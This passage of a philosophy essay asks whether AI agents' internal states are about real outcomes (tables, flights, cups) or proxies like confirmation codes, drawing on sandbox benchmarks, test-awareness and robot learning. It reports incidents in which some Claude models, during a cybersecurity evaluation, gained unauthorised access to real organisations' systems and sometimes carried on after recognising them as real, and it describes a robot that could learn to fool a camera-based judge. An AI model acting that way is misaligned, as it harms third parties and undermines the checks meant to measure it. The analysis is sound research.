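If confirmation codes without tables look like all the others, rewarding the agent for tables can't teach it to tell them apart, but it can teach the agent to phone the restaurant. If the reward depends on the diner's report, a call that reveals a missing table gives the agent time to book somewhere else and earn a reward it would otherwise have lost. Calling takes time and earns the agent nothing if the reward depends on the code.

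The call is useful only if the person who answers has some other way of knowing whether there is a table. Suppose that staff who go and look say yes in 99% of the cases where there is a table and carelessly say yes in 10% of the cases where there isn't. A code followed by a yes raises the chance of a table from 96.9% to 99.7%. But if staff read the restaurant's record from a screen, they will say yes after every code that comes from a record, and the chance stays at 96.9%. Dretske's argument then also fails to show that the agent's state is about the table rather than the record, because the phone call and the code have the same source.

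A good second way to check the booking doesn't settle what the agent's note "table booked" is about, but what the agent does when its sources disagree is more revealing. Suppose a confirmation code has arrived, but the restaurant says over the phone that there is no booking. If the note is about the code, the call can't make it false, because the code has still arrived. An agent that crosses out the note after the call is treating the code as evidence for something else, either the restaurant's record or the table itself. To find out which, we would need a case where a waiter says that the booking is in the system but another party has the table. An agent that then looks for another restaurant is treating the table as what matters.

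The agent might only be following a rule to trust the latest message. We could test this by varying the source. The agent should give little weight to an automated phone line that reads out the record, or to an email from a different restaurant with the same name, but a lot to a waiter who has just walked past the table. If it weighs each message by how likely the source is to know about the table, it becomes hard to describe what the agent is doing without mentioning the table.

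This kind of checking is good evidence of distal content, but it doesn't seem necessary. A diner who never phones restaurants can still believe there is a table. Dretske later seems to have dropped the general requirement of learning new routes, which would have ruled out errors in innate perception.

Checking may not be sufficient either. A developer could write "always phone after booking" into the agent's instructions, and the agent might make the calls without having learned to get tables that way. On a historical theory, the calls help to fix the content only if training or learning kept them because they led to tables. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner contrasts his view with backward-looking ones such as Dretske's, which ground content in an agent's evolution or past learning. On a theory like Buckner's, the agent's readiness to correct its note might help to fix the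 content, wherever that readiness came from.

### Content from earlier training

A language model has processed an enormous amount of text about tables, restaurants and lost reservations before it makes its first booking. It may therefore already have states that are about tables, and the agent's note may use them. The discussion so far has left out this possibility by treating the agent's experience of booking as the only thing that could give the note content.

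Philosophers have given a similar answer about human thoughts. The earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry describes someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so evolution and learning can't have selected the desire for its results. The desire can still have content if it is built from concepts with their own histories, such as the concept of a tree. Likewise, "table booked, 7 pm" could get its content from the model's representations of tables, bookings and times. It would then be false if the restaurant was overbooked, even if the developers had only ever rewarded confirmation codes.

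This reply explains how an agent could be wrong about a table on its first booking, which the 1,000 bookings can't explain. We would treat a new waiter the same way, since his beliefs about tables don't depend on how the restaurant pays him.

However, the reply needs the earlier states to be about tables, and the distality problem applies to them as well. When a model learns to predict text, its success depends on the next word, just as the agent's reward in the first scheme depends on the code. The model's text does contain many routes to tables, including menus, furniture catalogues and complaints about wobbly legs, and Dretske's argument would suggest that the states are therefore about tables. But these routes also all pass through people writing about tables, so the argument might extend the content only as far as that writing, just as it extended it only as far as the restaurant's record.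 Training for accuracy, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, is probably a better candidate for extending the content to tables themselves, since a judge can reject a well-written sentence because it doesn't match the world.

It is also uncertain whether models build complex states out of simpler ones in the way the reply assumes. Philosophers and psychologists haven't agreed on which concepts are simple even in human thought.

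Later training could also change what the agent's states are about. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but their flippers no longer have the function of flight. Because of cases like this, some philosophers hold that recent selection determines function. If developers rewarded an agent for obtaining confirmation codes for long enough, the state that marks a booking as finished might acquire the function of tracking codes. The model's word "table" could still refer to tables, because the model would go on using it in conversations about furniture and dinner parties. If the agent then received a code when no table was booked, it might tell a user "You have a table at 7 pm". That sentence would be about a table and false, even though the state that led the agent to stop searching was about a code and accurate.

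We could test the agent by giving it a valid confirmation code and a message that the restaurant has closed for good. If it correctly explained that nobody could eat there that evening but still marked the task as finished, its words and the state controlling its actions would probably be about different things.

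## Can training on simulated tools give content about real outcomes?

Developers can't let an untrained agent practise on real restaurants, because it would make many bookings that nobody meant to keep. They can instead let it practise in a sandbox, where a booking produces a record and a confirmation code but reserves no table. If an agent's history helps to determine what its states are about, it's unclear how this agent's states could be about real bookings, because none of the bookings it learned from involved a restaurant.

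### An airline with no aircraft

One of the most widely used of these environments is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has to follow the company's policies, and its tools read and change a database. An airline task goes roughly like this:

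1. The database starts in a fixed state, b₀.
2. The simulated customer asks for a flight and answers the agent's questions.
3. The agent looks up flights, checks the policies and calls a tool that writes a reservation into the database.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the database, b_T, with the one correct state, b*, which the designers of the task specified in advance.

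According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the two states are identical and its messages contain all the information that the task requires:

reward = 1 if b_T = b* and every required string appears in the agent's messages, and 0 otherwise

The program checks the agent's messages only for particular strings of characters. If the required string were "120", both "I have refunded your $120" and "I can't refund your $120" would pass this check. So the test is much stricter about what the agent does to the database than about what it tells the customer.

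Later benchmarks have extended the design. τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks and gives the simulated customer tools too, much as a helpline caller can change the settings on their own phone. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-TAU Bench, in which the agent builds a form or other interface for the customer to use. Thinkingbox-bench, from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), also penalises side effects, so an agent that handles a claim correctly can still fail if it changes the customer's coverage without permission.

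| Benchmark | What the agent works with | What settles success |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | A simulated customer and a database, in 165 tasks | The final database state and the required information |
| ToolSandbox | A simulated user and 34 tools, in 1,032 scenarios | Milestones during and after the run, and no forbidden events |
| AppWorld | Nine imitation apps, in 750 tasks | Tests of the final state, including tests for unintended changes |
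| UI-TAU Bench | Ten business domains, in 1,000 tasks | An exact match with the correct database state |
| Thinkingbox-bench | A simulated customer and business tools | The state of the business software, side effects and the dialogue |

All of these checks compare data with data, so an agent could get full marks on every benchmark in the table without anybody travelling or receiving a parcel.

Agents can also be trained in environments of this kind. *UserBench* (2025) describes one where agents can learn from a simulated user without human annotators. *MUA-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train agents that talk to users while calling tools. According to *T1-Bench* (2026), a method called APIGen-MT generates practice conversations by starting from a plan of connected tool calls, building a conversation around it and improving the result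 using a language model as a judge. With these methods, a model could learn to book flights without contact with any airline or passenger.

### A year of simulated snacks

A τ-bench run stops when the conversation ends, so nothing that happens later can affect the reward. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) follows the consequences for longer. The agent runs a vending machine business. It can send emails, research products with a search engine, and check its stock and money. For the physical work, it has to instruct a second agent, which stands in for the people or robots who would do that work in a real business. The second agent has tools for stocking the machine, collecting the cash and setting prices. Every action moves the simulated clock forward, and the agent can also wait for the next day.

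The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year, and in a variant called Arena several agents compete, each running one machine, according to *AutoVend* (2026). Other recent benchmarks simulate a supermarket or up to four online shops that share a warehouse. The main measure of an agent in these benchmarks is how much money its business accumulates.

An agent that treated "order confirmed" as the end of the task would do badly here, because stock that doesn't sell costs it money weeks later. Developers could build the same lesson into a restaurant-booking sandbox by making 3% of confirmed bookings have no table and having the simulated diner complain the next day. An agent trained there would have a reason to phone the restaurant before reporting success. Its states might come to track whether the simulated restaurant was holding a table, and not just whether a confirmation code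 had arrived. That would solve a version of the distality problem inside the sandbox, but the "table" would be another entry in the same program.

Vending-Bench is partly connected to the real world because its search engine, Perplexity, is a real service. The agent can use it to find out which chocolate bars exist and roughly what they cost. But the agent's sales are simulated, whereas the agent in Anthropic's Project Vend ran a real shop.

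### Why the practice seems to be about a program

Suppose an agent has made 100,000 practice bookings, and training has shaped a state that makes it stop when a booking is complete. Training kept that state because, when it occurred, the database usually matched the designers' answer. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, reference requires both information and a history of selection, and here both seem to connect the state to entries in a test database. No real tables were reserved in practice, so we can't argue, as we at least could with live bookings, that training rewarded booking codes because they usually went with tables.

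The version of success semantics that starts from sensory inclinations gives a similar result by a different argument. If scientists move someone's brain to a vat, this version implies that her lowest-level representations are about the program that supplies her sensations. When she tries to eat something that looks like a cherry, she still experiences a cherry-like taste, so she isn't mistaken about a missing cherry. A representation at this level implies little about what the world is ultimately made of. Similarly, if an agent's basic tendency is to keep going until it receives a code, the states that guide its requests in a sandbox are about the imitation tool, as they were in the dry run.

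These two arguments conflict when an agent trained in a sandbox is released. The vat argument depends on what would satisfy the brain's inclinations now, so if the scientists put the brain back in its body, the same states would be about cherries again. By the same reasoning, the agent's lowest-level states are about real booking servers as soon as developers release it, whatever it practised on. A critic has to rely on the historical argument to show that those states are still about test software.

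The clearest example of the historical argument is an experiment by Hill and colleagues (2020), who trained an agent in a three-dimensional virtual environment in two phases. In the discovery phase, the agent moved around and received a line of text such as "This is a dax" each time it looked at an unfamiliar object. In the instruction phase, the researchers shuffled the positions of the agent and the objects, gave the agent an instruction such as "pick up a dax", and rewarded it if it picked up the right object.

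In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say there is little doubt that this agent achieves referential grounding, but they add that its function is relative to the virtual world in which it can move. When the agent learned "dax", its success depended on the position of a virtual object. Nothing in that training would make the word refer to a wooden dax that somebody carved later. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed in 1968, obeyed typed instructions to move blocks around in a simulated scene, and Winograd had fixed by hand which virtual object each word corresponded to. The agent that learned "dax" acquired its connections through success and failure instead, but they also linked words to virtual objects.

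### Words the model already had

"Dax" was a new word for the agent, but a booking agent's model may already have states about tables and flights from learning to predict text. A medical student who practises on an actor still means pain by "pain", because she learned the word elsewhere. Similarly, the booking agent's states might keep their content during sandbox training and afterwards.

If, as this reply implies, "flight" means a real flight throughout the practice, then "You're booked on the morning flight to Seattle" is false in every run, since there is no such flight, and the program rewards the agent anyway. The agent would get no extra reward for having a state that responded to whether a real flight existed. A hundred thousand runs like this seem more likely to weaken the connection between the agent's reports and real flights than to strengthen it. The student avoids this problem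 because she knows that the patient is acting and joins in the pretence. The agent might avoid it too, if it represented its practice runs as exercises.

Practice with simulated tools probably does less damage to the meanings of words. The simulated customer is a language model trained on text that people wrote, so it talks about flights much as people do. As the agent learns to answer it, "flight" keeps its usual connections with airports, luggage and delays. But earlier text gives little or no meaning to a label that the model first meets in the sandbox, such as a booking tool's status label "H2" for a table on hold. Labels that a model learns only from a tool may also be the ones that matter most in deciding when to stop.

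It is also unclear how much content an agent can inherit from learning to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same parameters. One learned to predict text and was then trained further on people's preferences, while the other only learned to predict text and matches the first by coincidence. They conclude that the second model has whatever reference text prediction alone can provide, but lacks the reference the first gained from its further training. They argue only tentatively that text prediction can provide any reference, and find this most plausible in domains with strict rules, such as board games. So a booking agent's best source of content about real tables is probably its training for accuracy. The reply is stronger if developers continue that training alongside the practice runs, and weaker if the practice runs come last and make up most of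 the further training.

### Keeping the model that works

A manufacturer can test smoke alarms with a spray that contains no smoke, but the alarms' function is still to detect smoke. People bought earlier alarms of the same design, and the manufacturer kept making that design, because the alarms worked in burning houses. Similarly, developers train agents in a sandbox but want a product that books real restaurant tables, so they are likely to drop a model that fails customers, even if it did well in the sandbox. So real outcomes could still select the agent's states.

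Selecting agents by their real-world results provides very little information about any particular internal state. Suppose developers train 20 versions of an agent on mock bookings, try them all with real customers and release the best. Choosing one version out of 20 gives them at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the real world, roughly as much as four yes-or-no answers. Each version, by contrast, has been through 100,000 practice runs. The versions also differ in thousands of ways, so the winner may have won because it was polite, and its state for "booking complete" may have survived because it happened to be in a polite model.

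Natural selection also works on whole animals, but over so many generations that a better heart can make a difference by itself. To get something comparable, developers would need a long series of releases in which real bookings affected which version survived each time.

Real outcomes can also affect the design of the sandbox, because developers can change it when an agent does well there but badly with real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) looks for this kind of mismatch in τ-bench. It replaces the simulated customer with people, keeps the agent and the reward the same, and measures how far the simulated customers' behaviour differs from people's. *Lost in Simulation* describes simulated users in its subtitle as unreliable proxies for human ones. If developers used such findings to make their simulated customers more realistic, real people would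 influence which of the agent's states survive training.

Real people influence only the conversation this way. The person who asked for a flight from New York to Seattle in that study was following role-playing instructions and had no journey to make, and the reward still came from comparing two states of a database. For bookings to have a similar influence, developers would have to measure how often real restaurants give a table away, build that rate into the sandbox, and measure again when it changes. Real tables would then partly explain why the agent behaves as it does, even though it had never booked one. In this form the reply seems to succeed, but it requires developers to collect information about real outcomes that they usually don't have.

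Some supporters of the reply would say that the developers' purpose is enough, without any process of selection. They would say the agent's function is to book real tables because its developers built it to do that. But this gives the agent's states the same kind of meaning as an entry in a paper reservation book, whose meaning depends on what somebody intends by it.

### Are virtual bookings real?

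The philosopher David Chalmers has argued, most fully in his book *Reality+* (2022), that virtual things are real. On his view, a virtual object is a structure of data inside a computer, which exists and affects other things, including people. He also argues that someone who had spent their whole life in a simulation would have mostly true beliefs. The tables in their world would be made of data, so they would be right when they believed there was a table in front of them.

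If Chalmers is right, an agent in a sandbox deals with real things. When Hill and colleagues' agent picks up a dax, it picks up a real, though virtual, object, so its reference is relative to the virtual world only in the sense that the object is there. Similarly, a practice booking makes a real change to a database.

This doesn't settle whether the booking agent can refer to a table in a restaurant, because a virtual table, though real, is not the table the diner wants to sit at. Chalmers allows that a virtual thing isn't always a real thing of the same kind. For example, a kitten in a video game isn't a real kitten, although software that imitates a calculator really calculates.

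Restaurant bookings are an intermediate case. A real booking is usually a database entry already, so a practice booking may be made of exactly the same kind of data. The difference is that staff keep a table free when they see the real entry. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe games as having worlds of their own, with rules that exist outside language. An agent that announces a legal chess move in text has really moved, but announcing a booking in text doesn't give anyone a seat unless the restaurant's staff act on it.

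A defender of sandbox training could argue that the agent's state is not specifically about practice tables. It may represent only that something will accept the request and keep a place, whether that is a restaurant or a program. Such a state would be true both in training and with a real booking, and it would be false, as it should be, when an overbooked restaurant kept no place. But it would also be true if the developers secretly switched the live agent to a sandbox that simulated keeping a place, and a diner who arrived to find no booking would probably say the agent had been wrong.

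### Correction by real customers

Developers can continue to train an agent after its release, using results from real bookings. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the agent might not need much real experience before its states are about real tables. They imagine a model whose randomly set parameters happen to match those of a trained model exactly. In their view, none of its states refer to anything, because it has no history, but even brief further training would begin to give them functions that involve the world. If that is enough for a model with no history, it should be enough for one trained in a sandbox.

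Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an objection from Grindrod, who finds it odd that a relatively minor procedure at the end of training could determine whether a model's states are about things, when the earlier training is what makes the model impressive. They answer that the quality of a system's output is a separate question from whether its states refer, since some very simple organisms have states that refer. A small amount of training can matter a great deal if it introduces a standard of success that depends on the world.

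That seems a fair answer for a model that had no such standard before. The sandbox agent already has one, which it has been meeting for 100,000 runs. Suppose that developers now train it on 1,000 real bookings, using reports from diners. On a historical theory, what its states are about depends on which successes explain why those states are still there, not on which kind of success is more common. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching an egg is still what sperm are for. If the agent did just as well with real restaurants as in the sandbox, the 1,000 real bookings might change almost nothing, and its states would probably have survived without them.

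It is easier to argue that the agent's states are about real tables where the simulation was wrong. Suppose that restaurants in the sandbox never overbook, so the agent learns there to stop as soon as a code arrives. After its release, diners report that some restaurants had no table for them on Fridays, and further training leads the agent to phone those restaurants first. The simulated restaurants can't explain this new behaviour, because they always had a table. The agent changed because real diners had nowhere to sit on some Fridays. There is therefore a good case that the state that makes the agent doubt a Friday code is about real tables, and a few hundred corrections could be enough to make it so.

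This will happen only if the correction comes from someone who knows about the table. If developers train a released agent on which of its requests real servers accepted, that will correct the sandbox's mistakes about servers but not its mistakes about tables.

### Telling a test from the real thing

Some models now write in their reasoning about whether they are in a test. This matters for the comparison with the medical student, whose words keep their ordinary meaning because she knows she is practising. In the best-documented recent cases, the models were wrong about whether they were in a test.

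Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find a piece of information hidden on another computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of one of three real organisations. According to Anthropic, the models at first treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

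The three models involved responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on, in two of them after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

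These models distinguished simulated systems from real ones in what they wrote, and the third also did so in how it acted, though one might have expected models trained and tested in simulations to have no use for the distinction. The third model changed course when it received evidence that the computer it had reached belonged to somebody outside the exercise, much as a booking agent might cross out its note after phoning the restaurant. This is hard to explain if the model's state was about "a target" in some sense that covered both simulated and real systems.

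Anthropic writes that in most cases the models held a false belief about whether the environment was real. This makes sense only if the belief was about the world outside the test. According to the vat argument, a model's lowest-level states would have been correct about whatever systems it was connected to, so there would have been no mistake. If we accept that the models were mistaken, we have to accept that some of their states were about more than whatever was answering their requests, just as the student's thoughts are when she wonders whether the patient is really an actor.

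The evidence is weaker on where that content came from and how far it extends. A model could sort its runs into "test" and "real" using features of the text, such as a date or an unusual name, without representing what makes a system real. The date that contributed to Mythos 5's conclusion suggests that something like this may have happened. A model whose training text mostly predates 2026 might treat that year as suspicious wherever it appeared, even when the date was correct, as it was here.

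A wrong conclusion can also be a reasonable one for a model that has met many simulations. Suppose that 99% of the runs of some kind are tests, and that signs of a real organisation appear in 90% of the real runs and in 30% of the tests, because designers add realistic details. The chance that a run with such signs is real is then:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

The numbers are invented, but Anthropic makes the same point when it says that realistic targets would not be clear evidence that a system was outside the simulation. A model could represent the difference between tests and reality and still guess wrong about which one it was facing nearly every time it mattered.

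A state that represents "this is a test" doesn't determine the content of the agent's other states. An agent might correctly classify a run as practice and still have a state for "booking complete" that tracks only codes, both in practice and with real customers. To check whether it does, researchers would have to locate the state that distinguishes practice from real use and change it, as Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's record of the board. Suppose they switched it from "practice" to "real" in the middle of a booking. If the agent then began asking the restaurant whether it was holding a table, the agent's idea of a completed booking would seem to include the table. If it wrote the same message as before, we would have learned only that the agent could tell when it was being tested.

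## What changes when robots learn from physical success and failure?

The language model in Google's SayCan robot did not learn from the robot's successes and failures, because it was not trained on them. Some newer robot models do learn from such results. For these models, whether a cup left the table can help explain why the model has the internal states it does, without an intermediary such as a booking server.

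### From camera images to movements

These systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe one that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built for a robot with two arms. It takes in:

- pictures from three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist
- the current positions of the joints and grippers
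- an instruction, such as "make me an espresso".

The model writes the next step as text, for example "pick up the coffee cup", and then produces joint angles and gripper commands at 50 a second. It started as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text. The developers then trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and kinds of robot.

In a typical demonstration, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. During training, the software mixes a short stretch of recorded movement, a, with random noise, ω, and the model predicts the difference between them. In simplified form, the error that training reduces is:

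error = ‖(ω − a) − prediction‖²

No term in this formula depends on what happened to the cup. The error is tiny if the model closes the gripper 5 mm to the left of the handle and leaves the cup on the table, but large if it reaches round the other side and lifts the cup.

Imitation therefore keeps the internal states that help the model copy the demonstrator's movements. Those states will often carry information about the cup, because the demonstrator was looking at it, just as a text predictor's states carry information about what the writers of its training text were describing. Outcomes influence training more loosely, because people mostly record attempts that work. But this selection can't separate the movements that made an attempt work from the demonstrator's habits.

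In reinforcement learning on a real robot, the robot tries a task and its reward depends on whether a person or an automated system labels the attempt a success. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that developers still use imitation by default to adapt a model to a particular robot, and that learning from deployed robots' results has only recently become practical at scale. Kris De Asis, a researcher quoted in Global Times' *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* (2026), similarly says that what many robots have learned is largely fixed once their training ends.

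### Ninety-six robots

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), researchers pooled the experience of up to 96 robots that shared one model. They used five tasks, one of which was packaging phones. Each round of learning went like this:

1. A robot attempts the task by itself. An operator labels the whole attempt a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. If the attempt succeeded, its recording goes into a shared store, and the model learns to imitate it.
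3. If the attempt failed, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end, and searches the store for similar moments in successful attempts.
4. Training uses those moments more often, and the updated model goes back to the robots.

The model never imitates the movements of a failed attempt. Failures only affect which successes it practises most.

The model is still learning by imitation, but now the outcome decides which movements it copies. This is quite close to natural selection, because a movement that ends in success leaves copies and one that ends in failure leaves none. The connection with success is also mathematical. Let J(θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ succeeds, τ a particular attempt, and p(τ) the probability that the model makes that attempt. If the stored successes came from the current model, then:

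∇J(θ) = J(θ) × average of ∇ log p(τ) over successful attempts

The symbol ∇ stands for the parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. The formula therefore implies that making past successes more probable also makes success more probable, at least for small changes.

The researchers tested the trained model on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 trials per task. Success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. On phone packaging, learning with 96 robots raised the rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, beyond what the model had achieved by learning from demonstrations and experts' corrections. Because the test robots were new, the gain is unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of one arm. The useful states probably track something that all the robots dealt with, such as the phones and their boxes.

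Amin and colleagues used far fewer attempts. Their robots made two rounds of 300 attempts each to learn to fold T-shirts and shorts, without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successes per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. For making espresso, they collected 414 attempts that the robot made alone and 429 in which an expert stepped in. Compared with a version that had learned the task from demonstrations, successes per hour more than doubled and failures fell by about half.

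Learning from outcomes can also produce behaviour that no demonstration contained. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot practised plugging in an Ethernet cable, using 15 minutes of robot data. Afterwards, half of its trials were faster than any of the human demonstrations, which imitation alone can't easily explain.

But learning from outcomes doesn't always help. In a simulated chess task reported in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded 29.9% of the time. Adding 1,000 of the model's own attempts, using Amin and colleagues' method, gave 30.0%. Imitating only the successful attempts gave 32.9%, but each figure comes from 1,000 trials, so a difference of three points could be chance. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations reached 60.2%. On a historical theory, outcomes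 that barely changed a model do little to explain its states, and so do little to determine what those states are about.

### Who decides that an attempt succeeded?

Strictly speaking, J(θ) is the probability that the operator *records* a success. An operator who glances at a closed box may not notice that the phone inside is upside down. Amin and colleagues also relied on people to judge each attempt on several measures of quality, and combined these judgements into a single label.

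Their model did not learn directly from that label. A second network learned to estimate, from the images, how many steps remained before the task would be finished. Each step cost 1 point and a failure cost a large penalty, so an estimate of −400 meant that success was about 400 steps away. The advantage of a movement is how much better things went than the estimate implied:

advantage = points over the next 50 steps + later estimate − earlier estimate

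Suppose the estimate goes from −400 to −330 over 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps further along than expected. If the advantage was high enough, the software added the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input for that movement. The model later received the same words when it had to perform well. So at each moment the model was learning from one network's estimate of what a person would later record. Movements from an expert's correction counted as positive whatever happened next.

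A model that compares camera images can replace the person who judges whether a robot succeeded. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a commercial vision-language model compared pictures from before and after each attempt at tasks such as putting a cube into a bowl. In one run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours without human labels. Across five runs, its average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9% when people judged it separately, and the final camera-based figure was 70.4%. In a separate test, the same model agreed with human labels on all 100 pairs of pictures, and four other models agreed on 95 to 98. A perfect score on 100 pairs is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

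An error rate of 3% matters little if the errors are random, but if the robot can cause an error, training may teach it to do so, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. From one camera, a cube just behind a bowl might look as if it were inside. If the judge passed every such attempt and the spot behind the bowl was easier to reach than the inside, the robot would learn to put cubes there. By the same reasoning as for booking codes, the state that ended the attempt would then be about how the scene looked to that camera.

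*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) compares two automatic judges on a real robot arm. The robot didn't improve reliably with the judge that struggled to tell near-successes from successes. More sensors may help. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project in which coding agents wrote the success checks. To check whether a cable tie was closed, an agent combined two camera angles to avoid false positives. For a pin insertion, it combined the pin's visual alignment with the gripper's height and an estimate of force.

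### Better news than a booking code

A robot's success signal can be wrong, but it has advantages over a booking code. The cup itself causes the signal by several routes, through the wrist cameras, the camera between the arms and the position of the closed fingers. With the booking code, Dretske's argument from multiple routes led only as far as the restaurant's record, because every message came from there. With the robot, the nearest thing the routes have in common is the cup, or at least its surface.

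The feedback also comes quickly. ENPIRE's check on the cable tie took less than 150 milliseconds, and Fang and colleagues' judge took 2.6 seconds on average. A shorter delay makes it easier to tell which movement affected the result, whereas a diner's complaint arrives after many other things could have gone wrong.

The robot can also try again with the same object, whereas a booking agent can't retry a reservation once its date has passed. Fang and colleagues left the objects where they were after each attempt and chose the next task based on their positions. If the judge wrongly decided that a cube was in the bowl, the robot might next try to take it out and fail. The earlier label would stay wrong, but the mistake would have led to a failed attempt.

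Retries can make a robot look more reliable than it is. ENPIRE achieved a success rate of up to 99% with up to eight attempts at each part of a task, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them could reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. But they weren't independent, because each attempt made use of the last failure. To do this, the system needs some state that distinguishes a finished job from an unfinished one, and that state can be wrong.

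These advantages depend on practice with real objects. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that developers will do most reinforcement learning for robots in simulation. If he is right, robots will raise the same problem as agents that practise in a sandbox. The Decoder reports that three coding agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two of them failed with real robots.

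### Making the world come out a certain way

In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training preserves some states of vision-language-action models because those states help produce actions that have the right results in the world. Their examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's series of models.

The suggestion is weakest for models that have learned only from demonstrations. Their training rewards them for matching a person's movements, and the success or failure of a movement affects training only by influencing which recordings people made and kept. The suggestion is much stronger for the phone-packaging model, which copied a movement only if the attempt had succeeded.

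It also matters which network learned from the outcomes. Fang and colleagues kept the large model's parameters fixed and trained a small network to adjust its movements. In the Ethernet experiment, Physical Intelligence also kept the large model fixed during practice and trained small networks alongside it. On a historical theory, success selected the states of the small networks, and the large model got no more from the robot's practice than SayCan's language model did. The fleet researchers and Amin and colleagues trained the vision-language-action model itself, so their results support the suggestion better.

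Even then, a state selected for getting phones into boxes works more like an instruction than a belief. It is satisfied if the phone ends up in the box, but it needn't represent that the phone is there. The estimates made by the second network in Amin and colleagues' system are closer to beliefs, because training corrects them to fit what happened. In one example, the estimate drops when the robot makes a mistake. An estimate could also be wrong, for instance if it put success seconds away just as the box was about to slip. But the training target came from human labels, so whether the estimates are about the box or the labels depends on how reliable the labels are.

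### Graspable, upright and full

Physical feedback can help a robot's internal state represent that an object has some property only if that property affects whether the robot's attempts succeed. The robot's sensors must also carry information about the property.

| Property | What it affects when a robot handles the object | Could physical feedback fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Graspable | Whether the fingers hold the object | Yes, for this kind of gripper |
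| Upright | Whether the coffee stays in the cup | Yes, if the robot handles cups with coffee in them |
| Full | Whether the cup spills when the robot tilts it | Yes, if a spill counts as a failure |
| Owner | Nothing | No |
| Price | Nothing directly, though expensive cups may be thinner | No, but it could fix "fragile" |
| Appointment | Nothing | No |

The contents in the first three rows may be narrower than the English words. A mug that is too wide for one gripper may be easy for another to grasp, so the robot's state would mean something like "graspable by this hand". This fits well with Nanay's account of the states that immediately guide action.

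Whether the robot can represent a cup as full depends on what counts as failure and what the robot can sense. In the espresso task, spilling the coffee counted as a failure, so fullness could affect the label. But the robot received images and joint positions, not direct force measurements, so it would have had to learn mainly from how a full cup looks. A robot that could feel the cup's weight could also use that to tell whether it was full.

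Robots can also learn from physical feedback about some properties that matter only to people. In a strict version of the laundry task, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar faced up. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Nothing falls or breaks when the collar faces down, so this is a failure only because people count it as one. But the collar's position is a fact about the shirt that a rater and a camera can both check.

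Ownership is different because it may not show on the object. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical mugs, and a robot picks up Ben's when Ana wanted hers. The grip, weight and images are the same as they would have been with hers. The developers could record a failure whenever the robot took somebody else's mug, and if Ana's had a blue stripe, the robot would learn to look for the stripe. But if Ana then gave that mug to Ben, the mug would stay the same and only the labels would change, because the people who supplied them knew about the gift.

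Some social facts have physical effects through a device. A shop's alarm may sound if a robot carries a jacket that hasn't been paid for through the door, and the robot could learn to avoid setting it off. But the alarm responds to a tag, and it will also sound if the customer has paid but the cashier forgot to remove the tag. The robot's state would be about the tag or the alarm, for the same reasons that the booking agent's state might be about the code.

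According to Physical Intelligence, the box-building robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes for chocolates in a real factory. A labelled box can involve both physical and social facts, such as the label's position and the product's price. Practice could teach the robot whether a label was in the right place, but a label with the wrong price would stick just as well, so sticking it on successfully wouldn't teach the robot whether the price was right.

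A robot waiter could likewise learn from practice what a table is, whether it is clear and whether a "reserved" card will stand up on it. But it couldn't learn from handling the table that the restaurant is keeping it for a particular diner at 7 pm. If the robot's states represent the reservation, that content must come from somewhere else, such as the text its model learned from or the people who correct it. The robot would also have to combine that content with what it learned by handling tables.

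## Do lucky successes and odd causal routes count?

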